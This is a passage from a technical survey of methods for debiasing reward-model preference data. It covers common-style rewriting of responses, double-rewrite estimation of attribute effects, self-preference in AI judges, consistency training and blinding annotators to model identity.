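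The benchmark *RM-Bench* (2024) uses a limited version of this procedure, in which GPT-4o removes the formatting marks from both the chosen and the rejected response without altering the content. In *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025) rephrased only one side when they built a test of role-play dialogue. Where a dataset had no preference pairs, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote candidate responses and rephrased the dataset's reference responses to bring the styles closer. This probably helps, but signs of rephrasing could then identify the reference response.

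The rewriting instruction should name a target style, because asking only for different wording can make two responses less alike. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B rewrite every response in their benchmark with new vocabulary and sentence structure but the same meaning. Word overlap between paired responses fell from 0.404 to 0.344.

Code allows a stricter check on content than prose does. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) had an outside model restyle Python programs, then ran the old and new versions on the same test cases and discarded the 2% whose outputs differed. A faulty program that passes this check still has the same faults, at least on those cases.

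### Finding what the rewrite left behind

The classifier in step 4 often still identifies the source model after rewriting. Sun and colleagues tested a classifier on four small open chat models, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. It was right for 96.3% of the original responses and 92.2% of the paraphrased ones. When they instead asked the models to answer in plain text without formatting, accuracy was 91.4%. The plain-text instruction therefore hid the source about as well as paraphrasing did, with no risk of rewriting errors. The paraphrasing prompt did not name a target style, so a stricter prompt might hide the source better.

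Some of the differences that remain after rewriting may be in content, so a developer should train a second classifier on style alone. Ma and colleagues used the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". If that classifier does no better than chance while one that reads the full text can still identify the source model, the remaining difference is probably in which facts each model includes, which a faithful rewrite shouldn't change. Both classifiers need enough data, because accuracy in Sun and colleagues' tests kept rising up to about 10,000 training examples.

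Ma and colleagues used their style classifier to distinguish chosen from rejected responses, all written by Gemini-3-Flash, and it was right 61–65% of the time. They conclude that style does not reliably identify the chosen response. But human preference labels are noisy enough that a reward model could still gain accuracy from such a cue.

Developers who control both generators can make the models more alike before generating any responses. Sun and colleagues trained two base models, from the Llama and Gemma families, on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would score 50%. The shared training removed much more of the source cue than paraphrasing did, but it may also make the two models' answers more similar in quality. Developers can't use this method with closed models or existing responses.

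### Labels from before or after the rewrite

When developers rewrite an existing dataset, its labels still describe the original responses, but the reward model is trained only on the rewritten ones. If the rewriter changed B's boiling time to 11 minutes, the old label would still mark B as worse, although both answers would now give the right time. Developers will be tempted to keep the old labels anyway, especially if people supplied them.

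Labels collected before the rewrite can also preserve a judge's preference for one model's style. Suppose 300 pairs contain equally good answers, and the judge picked A's answer in 80% of them because it used bold type. The rewrite removes the bold type, but the labels still favor A by 240 to 60. If the reward model can recognize A's answer in 90% of the rewritten pairs, choosing that answer matches the old label 74% of the time. A judge who saw only the rewritten text should split these pairs about evenly.

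New labels have a drawback too, because the judge can no longer give credit for useful layout, such as a table that compares six phone plans. Developers who want layout to count need to keep some pairs in their original form.

A sensible compromise is to have the same judge label a few hundred pairs before and after the rewrite, then read the pairs where the preference changed. Some will have changed because of style and others because the rewriter added or removed an error. If the judge is a reward model, its preference may also change because its scores are unstable. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes how GPT-4o replaced the words that most affected a reward model's scores, while keeping the meaning, until the ranking reversed. That was a deliberate search for failures, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary rewrite would reverse a ranking.

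Some pairs will be nearly identical after rewriting, and developers should drop them or label them as ties. Training on pairs that differ only in style can make a model worse. In the fact-learning experiments of *Style-Debiased DPO*, ordinary DPO lowered a Qwen3 model's score by 0.359 when about 87% of the rejected responses were factually correct. It lowered a Gemma 4 model's score by only 0.011 when about 27% were correct, though the two models may differ in other ways.

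### Scoring ordinary text after training on rewritten text

Like perfectly matched pairs, rewritten pairs give a reward model no direct training signal about greetings, headings or bold type, so its preferences for them can return when it scores ordinary answers.

Developers could avoid the mismatch by rewriting every answer before scoring it, but this adds a call to the rewriter for each score. In reinforcement learning, the reward would also depend on the rewriter's version of an answer. If the rewriter corrects 4 minutes to 11, the language model gets full credit for a wrong answer. The reward would also give the language model no incentive to lay out its answers clearly.

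The available experiments cover the reverse case, in which reward models are trained on ordinary text and tested on rewritten text. Razin and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and had GPT-4.1 paraphrase every test response or translate it into French or Spanish. Their separate reward models lost some accuracy. Ma and colleagues tested six existing reward models on responses before and after rewriting them, and average accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points. One model wrote all their responses, so there were no differences between generators for the rewrite to remove.

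These small losses are encouraging, but a reward model trained on rewritten text may do worse when it scores ordinary text. Ordinary answers vary far more in style than one rewriter's output, so the model would have to extrapolate from a narrow range of styles to a wide one.

### Judges and their own answers after a restyle

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a common style makes language models fairer judges of their own work. Two models answered 500 AlpacaEval prompts, and each then judged the pairs of answers. The researchers measured how often a judge picked its own answer and subtracted how often a panel of other strong models picked that answer. A positive difference suggests the judge favors itself. The panel agreed with human annotators on 74% of 100 sampled pairs.

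They then had DeepSeek-V3, which had written none of the answers, rewrite both responses in either an "attractive" or a humorous style. For this test, they removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel.

| Judge | Other model in the pair | New style | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 18.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 3.3% | 1.4% |
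| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0% | 1.2% |

The bias fell in all four cases but never reached zero. With 500 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so only the drop for Llama-3.1-8B is clearly larger than chance would explain.

Even that drop may not be entirely due to reduced favoritism, because poor judgment can also raise the measured bias. In another comparison, the panel preferred Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to its 70B counterpart's only 34% of the time. A judge that flipped a coin would pick the smaller model's answers 50% of the time and appear to have a bias of 16 points. If a rewrite improved those answers until the panel preferred them 45% of the time, the same judge's apparent bias would fall to 5 points, even though it was still flipping a coin. Random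 choices would give the 70B model a negative score, so they can't explain its small positive one.

It therefore matters whether DeepSeek-V3 improved the weaker answers, but the content check can't show whether it did. Chen and colleagues plotted numerical representations of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's responses before and after rewriting and found that the two sets largely overlapped. Changing one boiling time in a response would barely move its point on the plot. The check also didn't cover the 8-billion-parameter model, whose answers had the most room for improvement.

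Training both models on the same data also seems to have reduced the bias. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same dialogues, and the resulting models had biases of 2.1% and 1.1%. The official chat versions, which Meta and Alibaba trained with different data and methods, had biases of 6.1% and 7.6%.

### When the judge rewrote its competitor's answer

Mahbub and Feng used questions with known answers, which makes it easier to separate favoritism from quality. Five language models read long passages, chose one of four options for each question and gave a reason. Each model then judged its own answer against another model's. The researchers kept only pairs with one right and one wrong answer, and ignored judgments that changed when they swapped the order of the answers. They call self-preference harmful when the judge picks its own wrong answer over the other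 model's correct one.

In their first intervention, an outside model replaced two words of the judge's own answer with synonyms, and all five judges then picked the competitor's correct answer more often. In a follow-up with four more judges, accuracy on these cases rose by 3 to 7 percentage points, for example from 26.8% to 33.5% for Mistral-Small-24B. Human annotators saw no difference in quality between the original and altered answers. The swaps affected judges much less when they were comparing two other models' answers, which suggests that the swaps work by making a judge's own answer harder to recognize.

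When Mahbub and Feng included cases where the judge's own answer was right, the swaps raised overall accuracy for six of the nine judges but lowered DeepSeek-V3's by 2.8 points.

In the second intervention, each judge paraphrased the competitor's answer into its own style to remove the remaining stylistic cues. But the judges then recognized their own answers more often and picked their own wrong answers more often.

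Mahbub and Feng attribute this to shared beliefs. A judge can favor an answer because it resembles the judge's own writing or because the judge agrees with it. Once rewriting removes the stylistic difference, the judge picks the answer it agrees with, usually the one it gave earlier. To separate the two influences, they paired each option with a reason written by the model that had not chosen it. The three larger judges became more willing to accept the competitor's correct option when they had written the reason for it themselves, so authorship evidently still mattered to them. The two smaller judges became less accurate.

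Shared belief must be part of the explanation, since a model that misread a passage is likely to misread it again as a judge. But the edits themselves may also explain the results, because in both interventions the researchers altered only one answer, and the judge then preferred that answer less. Synonyms may have made the judge's own answer sound less natural to it, and paraphrasing may have made the competitor's reason vaguer or weaker. The quality checks that Mahbub and Feng describe cover the synonym swaps but not the paraphrases.

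The table compares the conditions that could distinguish the two explanations.

| Text altered | Rewriter | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's own answer, two words | Outside model | Fell |
| Judge's own code, restyled throughout | Outside model | Fell |
| Competitor's answer, paraphrased | The judge | Rose |
| Competitor's answer, paraphrased | Outside model | Not tested |
| Both answers | Outside model | Fell (Chen and colleagues) |
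| Both answers | The judge | Not tested |

In the code test, Mahbub and Feng appear to have restyled only the judge's programs. Accuracy on the harmful cases rose in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and competitor and stayed the same in the other 4, although some samples were very small. Thorough restyling therefore doesn't always bring self-preference back. It also didn't when Chen and colleagues restyled both answers, but they used open-ended prompts and a different measure.

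Using the judge as the rewriter, or rewriting only one side, therefore probably contributed to the increase. Testing the two untested conditions would show how much each choice mattered. If shared belief is the main cause, self-preference should also rise when an outside model paraphrases both answers to the passage questions. If the cause is instead that judges dislike altered text, self-preference should return to about its original level.

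Both explanations support having an outside model rewrite both responses in a preference pair. The shared-belief explanation also supports using a judge that wrote neither response, because a faithful rewrite can't remove a judge's mistaken opinion. These results concern the labels a judge assigns, and a reward model trained on those labels could still learn source cues from the text.

### Training reward models on paraphrases

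Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, ran the closest available training test. They started with HelpSteer2, a dataset in which each response has quality scores, and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrase every response. They then trained a reward model to predict the score $s$ of the original response $y$ and to give its paraphrase $\tilde y$ a similar score:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2\Big]$$

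The first term is ordinary training on human scores. The second penalizes any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase, weighted by $\alpha$, which is normally set to 10.

They tested the model on RewardBench and on versions of it with 28 kinds of alteration, including paraphrases, typing errors and added quotation marks. In the table, "standard" means a model trained without the second term. The paraphrase columns show the accuracy on the original text minus the reported drop.

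| RewardBench category | Original text, standard | Original text, consistency | Paraphrases, standard | Paraphrases, consistency | All alterations, standard | All alterations, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 64.0% | 60.0% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 72.8% | 75.0% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
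| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 81.7% | 79.4% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

With consistency training, accuracy fell less when the text changed, partly because it was lower on the original text. On paraphrases, the consistency-trained model did better than the standard model in two categories and worse in the other two. Its clearest gains were on alterations that were not in its training data. A simpler method, which added each paraphrase to the training data with the original's score, did slightly better on paraphrases in all four categories.

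Some of the accuracy lost on the original text may have depended on formatting cues. In RewardBench's math problems, the chosen response always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, while the rejected response puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one leading reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. A model that relies less on such formatting would score lower on the original test even if it judged mathematics equally well.

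Consistency training also helped when the reward models were used to choose answers. When they picked the best of 64 responses, or supplied such picks for further training, Llama-3-70B-Instruct preferred the consistency-trained model's results in up to 59% of comparisons. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had also written the training paraphrases, so some of this advantage could come from the judge and the reward model favoring similar wording.

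Consistency training could reduce a source preference that same-generator pairs leave untouched. Suppose generators A and B wrote equal numbers of responses, A's scores are one point higher on average, and the reward model can't detect quality. Ordinary training then gives a source weight of $b = 1$. If a share $\kappa$ of the source signal survives paraphrasing, adding the consistency term gives

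$$b = \frac{1}{1+\alpha(1-\kappa)^2}$$

With $\alpha = 10$, the weight falls to 0.09 if paraphrasing removes the signal completely, to 0.29 if half of it survives, and only to 0.91 if 90% survives. The method therefore depends on how well the rewriter hides the source, and Sun and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary paraphrases may not hide it well enough. Its advantage over a dataset containing only rewrites is that the reward model still trains on ordinary text.

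Wu and colleagues did not vary the generators or measure preference for a particular one. Ding and colleagues also trained a reward model, but they compared ways of turning annotators' rankings into pairs and ways of filtering the data. They did not compare training with and without rephrased text.

A direct test would train four reward models on mixed-generator pairs, one for each combination of text (original or rewritten) and labels (collected before or after the rewrite). Comparing the four would separate the benefit of cleaner text from that of cleaner labels. Each model should then score ordinary responses from generators absent from training, and pairs of equally good answers from A and B. A consistent preference for either generator on those pairs would reveal a remaining bias.

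## Measuring the errors that a rewriter adds

A model asked to change only the style of a response usually changes other things too, and those changes affect reward model scores. This does little harm in a preference pair if both responses are affected equally, but the rewriter often fixes more flaws in the weaker response and removes more of what was good in the stronger one.

### Rewriting twice

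In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure how much one attribute of a response, such as its length or positive tone, changes a reward model's score. Comparing the average scores of long and short responses doesn't measure this, because the long ones may also be more accurate. So they had GPT-4o rewrite each response to reverse the attribute and leave everything else alone. But GPT-4o also corrected typos, which raised the scores.

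Let $R(x,y)$ be the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\text{Re}(y,w)$ be a rewrite of $y$ that has the attribute if $w=1$ and lacks it if $w=0$. For a response that has the attribute, the single-rewrite estimator compares the original with its rewrite:

$$\delta_{\text{single}} = R(x,y) - R\big(x,\text{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

The double-rewrite estimator, RATE, replaces the original with a second rewrite that restores the attribute:

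$$\delta_{\text{double}} = R\big(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x,\text{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

For a response that lacks the attribute, both estimators work in the opposite direction. In the example below, the attribute adds 0.5 points to a response's score, and rewriting by GPT-4o adds the same 0.3 points in total whether it is done once or twice.

| | Original has the attribute | Original lacks it |
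|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Rewrite | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Single-rewrite estimate | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Double-rewrite estimate | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first column, the rewrite loses 0.5 and gains 0.3, so the single-rewrite estimate is only 0.2. Both rewritten texts include the same gain of 0.3, which cancels when RATE subtracts one from the other. The single-rewrite errors would also cancel in a dataset split evenly between the two columns. But if only the texts with the attribute had typos, the single-rewrite average would be 0.35, while RATE would still give 0.5.

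Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is right on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must not depend on the attribute or the rest of the content. If correcting typos were worth 0.3 points in texts with the attribute and 0.1 in texts without it, RATE would estimate the attribute's effect as 0.7 instead of 0.5.

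The proof also requires that errors don't accumulate from one rewrite to the next. Typo corrections don't, because a typo can be corrected only once. But if the second rewrite added another 0.3 points of polish, the estimate in the first column would be 0.8.

Rewriters can be better at adding an attribute than at removing one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated direct rewrites that added an attribute at 9.38 out of 10 and those that removed one at 7.97. These ratings cover overall quality, so they don't show how much of the difference came from unintended changes.

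### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues tested RATE by estimating how starting with a vowel affects a movie review's score, because the true effect should be zero. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. In one review with typos in 30% of its words, GPT-4o changed the opening and also corrected the typos, which raised the score from the reward model FsfairX from −7.6 to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the opening vowel and also scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate of the vowel's effect was therefore −2.0, while the double-rewrite estimate was zero. Over the whole dataset, adding more typos made the single-rewrite estimate more negative, but RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

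Another test measured how much length affects a sentiment classifier's scores, an effect that should also be close to zero. The researchers selected about 9,000 reviews and varied the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100%. The difference between the average scores of long and short reviews depended heavily on this share. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downward, while the RATE estimate did not drift.

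In a test on 5,148 responses, both rewriting methods gave fairly stable estimates of how helpfulness affects scores from the reward model ArmoRM. The second rewrite seems to matter most when the rewriter has a lot to correct and the faults are mostly on one side of the comparison.

On ordinary data, three reward models appeared much less sensitive to length under RATE than under a simple comparison of averages. The researchers suggest that much of the reported length bias comes from the evaluation data. That is plausible, but the true effect of length in these tests is unknown, and RATE measures only the effect of the kind of length that GPT-4o adds or removes.

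A second rewrite can't restore content that the first one deleted. A list of five hit songs scored 0.102. GPT-4o was asked to make it less helpful and wrote a single sentence that named no songs, which scored 0.059. GPT-4o was then asked to make that sentence helpful again, but the new version still named no songs and scored only 0.068. RATE's estimate of the value of helpfulness was therefore 0.009, compared with 0.043 from the single rewrite.

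### Unequal errors in preference pairs

Rewriting only one response in each pair leaves a cue that classifiers can easily learn. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, trained classifiers to tell human-written abstracts from rewrites by 23 language models. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a classifier trained on the model it had to detect typically caught 99.9% of that model's rewrites. Telling a rewrite from another model's original text may be harder, but the cue would probably still be detectable.

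Rewriting both responses changes the reward gap between them from $\Delta$ to

$$\Delta' = \Delta + (e_w - e_l)$$

where $e_w$ and $e_l$ are the amounts that unintended changes add to the chosen and rejected responses. Wu and colleagues assume that these amounts are equal when they expect a stylistic change to both responses to leave the ranking alone. Their own example of a paraphrase shows how unequal the changes can be. The chosen answer, "Dolphin and shark," only changed its word order, while the rejected one grew from 8 words to 14. Similarly, *CLEAR* (2025) found that language models shortened argumentative texts, except in a collection whose texts were already short. A rewriter can therefore change the difference in length between two responses even when it follows the same instruction for both.

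A rewriter damages the labels most directly when it repairs the weaker response, for example by correcting B's boiling time when it finds nothing to correct in A's answer. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that rewriting by DeepSeek V4 Pro lowered the failure rate of replies from 72% to 47% for Claude Opus 5 and from 25% to 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which narrowed the gap between them from 47 points to 34. But DeepSeek was told to improve the replies, so a rewriter told to preserve mistakes should narrow the gap less.

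Telling a model not to make corrections only partly prevents them. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tested models that transcribe text from images containing deliberate misspellings. Explicitly telling the models to leave the misspellings alone reduced the extra transcription mistakes by roughly 30–50%.

A rewriter can also drop more from the stronger response. Suppose A's answer contains 10 useful details and B's contains 4. If the rewriter drops a fifth of the details from each, the difference shrinks from 6 to 4.8. A word limit would make this worse because it forces more cuts in the longer answer.

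A rewriter has little to change in text like its own. If it shares A's habits, most of its accidental errors will therefore be in B's text. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection* (2025) uses a detection method that relies on language models editing machine-written text less than human text. The paper hypothesizes that models edit their own text least.

A developer can look for this with the similarity score in *Learning to Rewrite* (2024):

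$$D(y,\tilde y) = 1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(y,\tilde y)}{\max(|y|,|\tilde y|)}$$

Here $\tilde y$ is the rewrite, $|y|$ is the length of $y$, and $\text{Lev}$ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. If A's answers average 0.9 and B's average 0.5, the rewriter has mostly restyled B's answers. Typical scores vary by subject, so A and B should be compared on the same prompts.

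### How much content rewrites lose

Nakajima and Mizuno measured how much content survived in 91,953 rewrites of scientific abstracts. The average share of numbers that survived ranged from 75% for Llama 4 Maverick to 90% for Muse-Glimmer, a 2026 model from Meta. The researchers counted abstracts with no numbers, about a third of the total, as having kept them all. Excluding those abstracts lowers the range to roughly 63–86%. The average share of names and technical terms that survived ranged from 70% for GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the newest models in the study, to 87%.

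These figures probably overstate the loss from a careful common-style rewrite, because each model first reduced the abstract to bullet points and then expanded them. The count also treated a number as lost if it changed format, such as from 0.37 to 37%. However, two people who read 80 of the rewrites found real changes in content. One rewrite added a titration procedure that wasn't in the original, and another dropped the word "weakly" from a reported increase.

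Embedding similarity scores, which compare numerical representations of two texts' meanings, mostly miss such losses. In the same study, the similarity between original and rewrite averaged 0.90–0.95 for every model, compared with 0.11 for two unrelated abstracts. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) relied mainly on embedding similarity to check its rewrites and had people compare only 20 pairs of texts.

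Paraphrasing can also make a true statement false. According to *FormInv* (2026), GPT-4o used "if and only if" to restate some theorems that hold in only one direction, and it turned the statement that 0 divides $n$ into an undefined division by zero.

### Comparing the facts

The most direct check is to compare each rewrite with its original, claim by claim. A typical prompt, such as the one in *VoirDire* (2026), includes an instruction to keep every fact, number, name and claim, but it is harder to get the rewriter to keep the original's mistakes.

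Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) address the same problem for mathematical proofs in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, because a rewriter that silently fixes a flawed proof makes it look correct. They forbid silent repairs and use a second model call to check each part of the rewrite against the original for added, missing, weaker or stronger claims, regardless of whether the proof is right. If the check finds a discrepancy, the rewriter tries again, up to three attempts in total. Dropping this check saved about a quarter of the cost and made error detection only slightly worse. The check should be more useful for preference data, where one silent repair can make a label false.

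After the third attempt, their method uses the rewrite even if it still has discrepancies. A developer of preference data should drop the pair instead, but should count how many pairs this removes. The rewriter is most likely to change an answer's content when the answer has an obvious mistake, and pairs with such answers also have some of the largest quality contrasts.

The checker also needs testing. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) planted one change in each of 80 passages, such as replacing "often" with "always" or "roughly" with "exactly". Four models then judged whether the meaning had survived. In one condition the rest of the passage stayed the same, and in another Gemma had reworded everything except the altered sentence. The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved the passage.

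| Judge | Rest unchanged | Rest reworded | Reworded, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The checklist told the judges to examine claims, qualifications, negation, certainty, frequency, scope and causes. It made a large difference, but Kaliutau didn't test how often it leads judges to reject faithful paraphrases. The only harmless change in the study was an added heading, which GLM rejected 10% of the time when using the checklist.

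Developers can plant errors in their own rewrites in the same way, for example by changing a boiling time. Suppose the checker catches 60% of the planted errors and flags 3% of the ordinary rewrites. If it raises no false alarms and catches natural errors at the same rate, about 5% of the ordinary rewrites contain an error (3% divided by 0.6). Estimating this rate separately for the chosen and rejected responses would show whether one group has more errors.

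### Comparing labels and rewriting back

A second check is to have one judge label a sample of pairs before and after the rewrite, but similar overall results can hide changes that offset each other. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), GPT-4.1 had to identify the step at which a task went wrong. Paraphrasing part of its input turned 12 right answers wrong and 16 wrong answers right, so accuracy barely changed, but 44 of its 285 answers were different. Human reviewers had found no material change of meaning in a sample of 60 paraphrases. Developers should therefore also have the judge label some originals twice, to see how many labels change without a rewrite.

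The direction of the label changes is more informative than their number. If 50 labels change and 40 of them move toward B, the shift is unlikely to be due to chance. Comparing the facts in those 40 pairs should show whether the rewriter corrected B's mistakes or only removed a style that favored A.

An unchanged label doesn't prove that a rewrite kept the content. *FormInv* describes an audit that flags a paraphrase when its truth no longer matches the label. In one test, the audit caught all eight errors that had reversed a statement's truth, but missed a faulty paraphrase whose truth still matched its label. Similarly, a rewriter could change the boiling time in answer B from 4 minutes to 3 without changing which answer is preferred.

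RATE suggests a third check, rewriting each response into the common style and then back into its original style. If the rewriter changed only style, the reward should return to its starting value. If A's answers average 1.0 before and after the round trip but B's rise from 0.4 to 0.7, the rewriter has probably improved B's answers by 0.3 points. In a similar test, Reber and colleagues reversed the sentiment of HH-RLHF responses twice, and ArmoRM's scores did not return to their original distribution.

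Rewriting 25,000 movie reviews twice for the round trip cost about $60. But the round trip detects only changes that affect the score. In one of those reviews, GPT-4o changed the writer's girlfriend to an ex-girlfriend in the first rewrite and kept the mistake in the second, and the reward changed by only 0.1.

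## Hiding model identity and style from human annotators

Blinding annotators to the source model keeps their opinions of that model or its company out of the labels, but unlike rewriting, it leaves every source cue in the training text.

Suppose generators A and B write equally good answers, but annotators can see the generators' names and choose A 57% of the time because of its reputation. A reward model that can recognize A's text but can't detect quality then fits a source weight of $b = \ln(0.57/0.43) \approx 0.28$, which hiding the names would reduce to zero.

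### Four levels of blinding

| What the project hides | What this prevents | What can still bias the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Model names, with sides randomized | Votes for a brand, or for the side where the stronger model usually appears | A response that names its own model |
| Statements in which a model names itself | Votes cast after an accidental reveal | House style |
| House style | Votes for a recognized model, or for its layout and tone | Typical mistakes and gaps in knowledge |
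| Which response the project hopes will win | Votes meant to please the project | Hints in the instructions, training or feedback |

The project has to hide model names and shuffle which side each answer appears on, separately for each annotator. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a protocol that does this and stores the key linking answers to models where the judges can't access it. Its judges were AI models, but the procedure would suit human annotators just as well.

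Models sometimes name themselves in their answers, as in "I'm ChatGPT", and the name may be false. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that 36 of 102 surveyed models identified themselves as a different model on at least one prompt. A false name harms a label as much as a true one, because the annotator then judges the answer by the wrong brand.

Hiding model names alone does not hide a model's house style. AI judges keep most of their preference for their own answers even when they can't see names, according to *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026). To hide style as well, a project can strip the formatting or show annotators a common-style rewrite, though any rewrite risks adding errors.

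Project staff can reveal which model they hope will win by writing instructions that praise a habit only one of the models has, or by correcting annotators mainly when they vote against the new model. The people who train and check annotators should therefore not know which model wrote which response either.

### Asking annotators to guess

The standard check is to ask annotators which model they think wrote each response. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) describes a version for AI evaluators of web pages. The researchers replaced every name on a page, then asked each evaluator which real brand the page belonged to. With human annotators, the question should come after they have cast all their votes, or go to a separate group, because it encourages people to look for signs of authorship.

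Annotators' guesses about which model wrote each answer need careful scoring because people's guesses depend on what they like. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that people who like a work tend to think a human made it. If model A wins 70% of the votes, an annotator can be right 70% of the time by always guessing that A wrote the answer they preferred. Calculating accuracy separately for votes for A and votes against it shows whether this is happening.

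| Annotator | Correct when they voted for A | Correct when they voted for B | Overall | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses that A wrote the preferred answer | 100% | 0% | 70% | 50% |
| Recognizes the generators' styles 80% of the time | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The average in the last column is the one to use. With 200 guesses, chance is an unlikely explanation only if that average is about 58% or higher.

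The chance level also depends on how often people give each answer. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts tried to identify which counseling transcripts had an AI therapist. They were right 56% of the time, which the paper compares with the 67% they would have scored by calling every transcript AI. But they said "AI" for only about 56% of the transcripts, and random guessing at that rate would be right 52% of the time. Their small advantage over random guessing wasn't statistically significant.

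Each level of blinding needs its own question:

- **Names and sides:** include some pairs in which one model wrote both responses, and check that the left one wins about half the time.
- **Self-naming:** ask annotators to report any response that names a model or company, and count what the filter missed.
- **House style:** ask for the generator, and score the guesses as in the table.
- **The project's hopes:** ask which response the project wants to win. If most annotators give the same answer, something has leaked, even if they are wrong.

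### The same text under a different author's name

Knowing an author's name can change how people judge a text. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) gave 556 people pairs of short passages that retold one story in a given style, one by Raymond Queneau and one by GPT-4, and asked which passage matched the style better. Participants chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time with no labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. Correct labels were therefore enough to make Queneau's passages the more frequent choice.

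Some of that effect may come from respect for Queneau, because the labels named him. The researchers repeated the test using neutral labels such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but only with AI judges.

*Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* (2025) comes closer to ordinary preference labeling. Its 846 participants chose between a human answer and a chatbot's answer to popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow. Revealing the sources shifted choices toward the human answers, but by at most 3 percentage points, according to the main estimate. The researchers clustered their standard errors by gender, which gives too few clusters for a reliable significance test.

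Ratings of single texts give mixed results:

- In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people rated medical advice labeled as written by a human, an AI or both. The human label raised ratings of empathy by 0.27 standard deviations and of reliability by 0.28, compared with the AI label. A rating under the human label would then beat one under the AI label about 58% of the time. The label had no effect on how easy people found the advice to understand.
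- Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, had 254 people read a story of about 200 words labeled as human-written, AI-written or neither. The label had no reliable effect on ratings of creativity, enjoyment or originality, though people thought the "human" stories had taken far longer to write.
- Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* describes a study of more than 1,500 people who read AI-written policy messages. Labels changed who they thought had written the messages but not how persuasive the messages were.

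The studies may disagree in large part because they measured different things. Labels seem to affect ratings of warmth, trust and style more than judgments of whether an argument works. Preference votes combine all of these, so it seems reasonable to expect a small effect, from the low single digits to about 7 points.

There is much less evidence about how people respond to one company's name versus another's. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), 403 US adults debated a chatbot introduced as either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI". Both were GPT-4o. Before the debate, people trusted the Chinese chatbot's character and intentions less, but it changed their attitudes just as much. Each person debated only one chatbot and never compared two answers, so a national label could still affect a side-by-side vote.

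A model's advertised rank may also affect how people rate it. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026), 173 people chose between a model advertised as five-star and a more energy-efficient three-star one, both GPT-4o mini. Those who chose the five-star model reported higher satisfaction (a median of 6.00 against 5.33) and higher quality (5.33 against 5.00). Because participants picked the model themselves, the two groups may have differed from the start.

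No one seems to have published an experiment in which human annotators saw the same answer under the names of two real AI companies. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) swapped the names of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but used the models themselves as judges. A developer could easily run the experiment with people by adding a few hundred falsely labeled pairs to a normal annotation job and telling annotators afterward that the names were false.

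### Recognizing a model in an anonymous arena

Arenas are public websites where visitors compare anonymous models, and their votes are a common source of preference data. On the best known, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from "Model A" and "Model B". The site reveals the models' names only after the visitor votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) concludes that voters therefore can't judge a model by its reputation, but this is true only if they don't recognize the models' styles.

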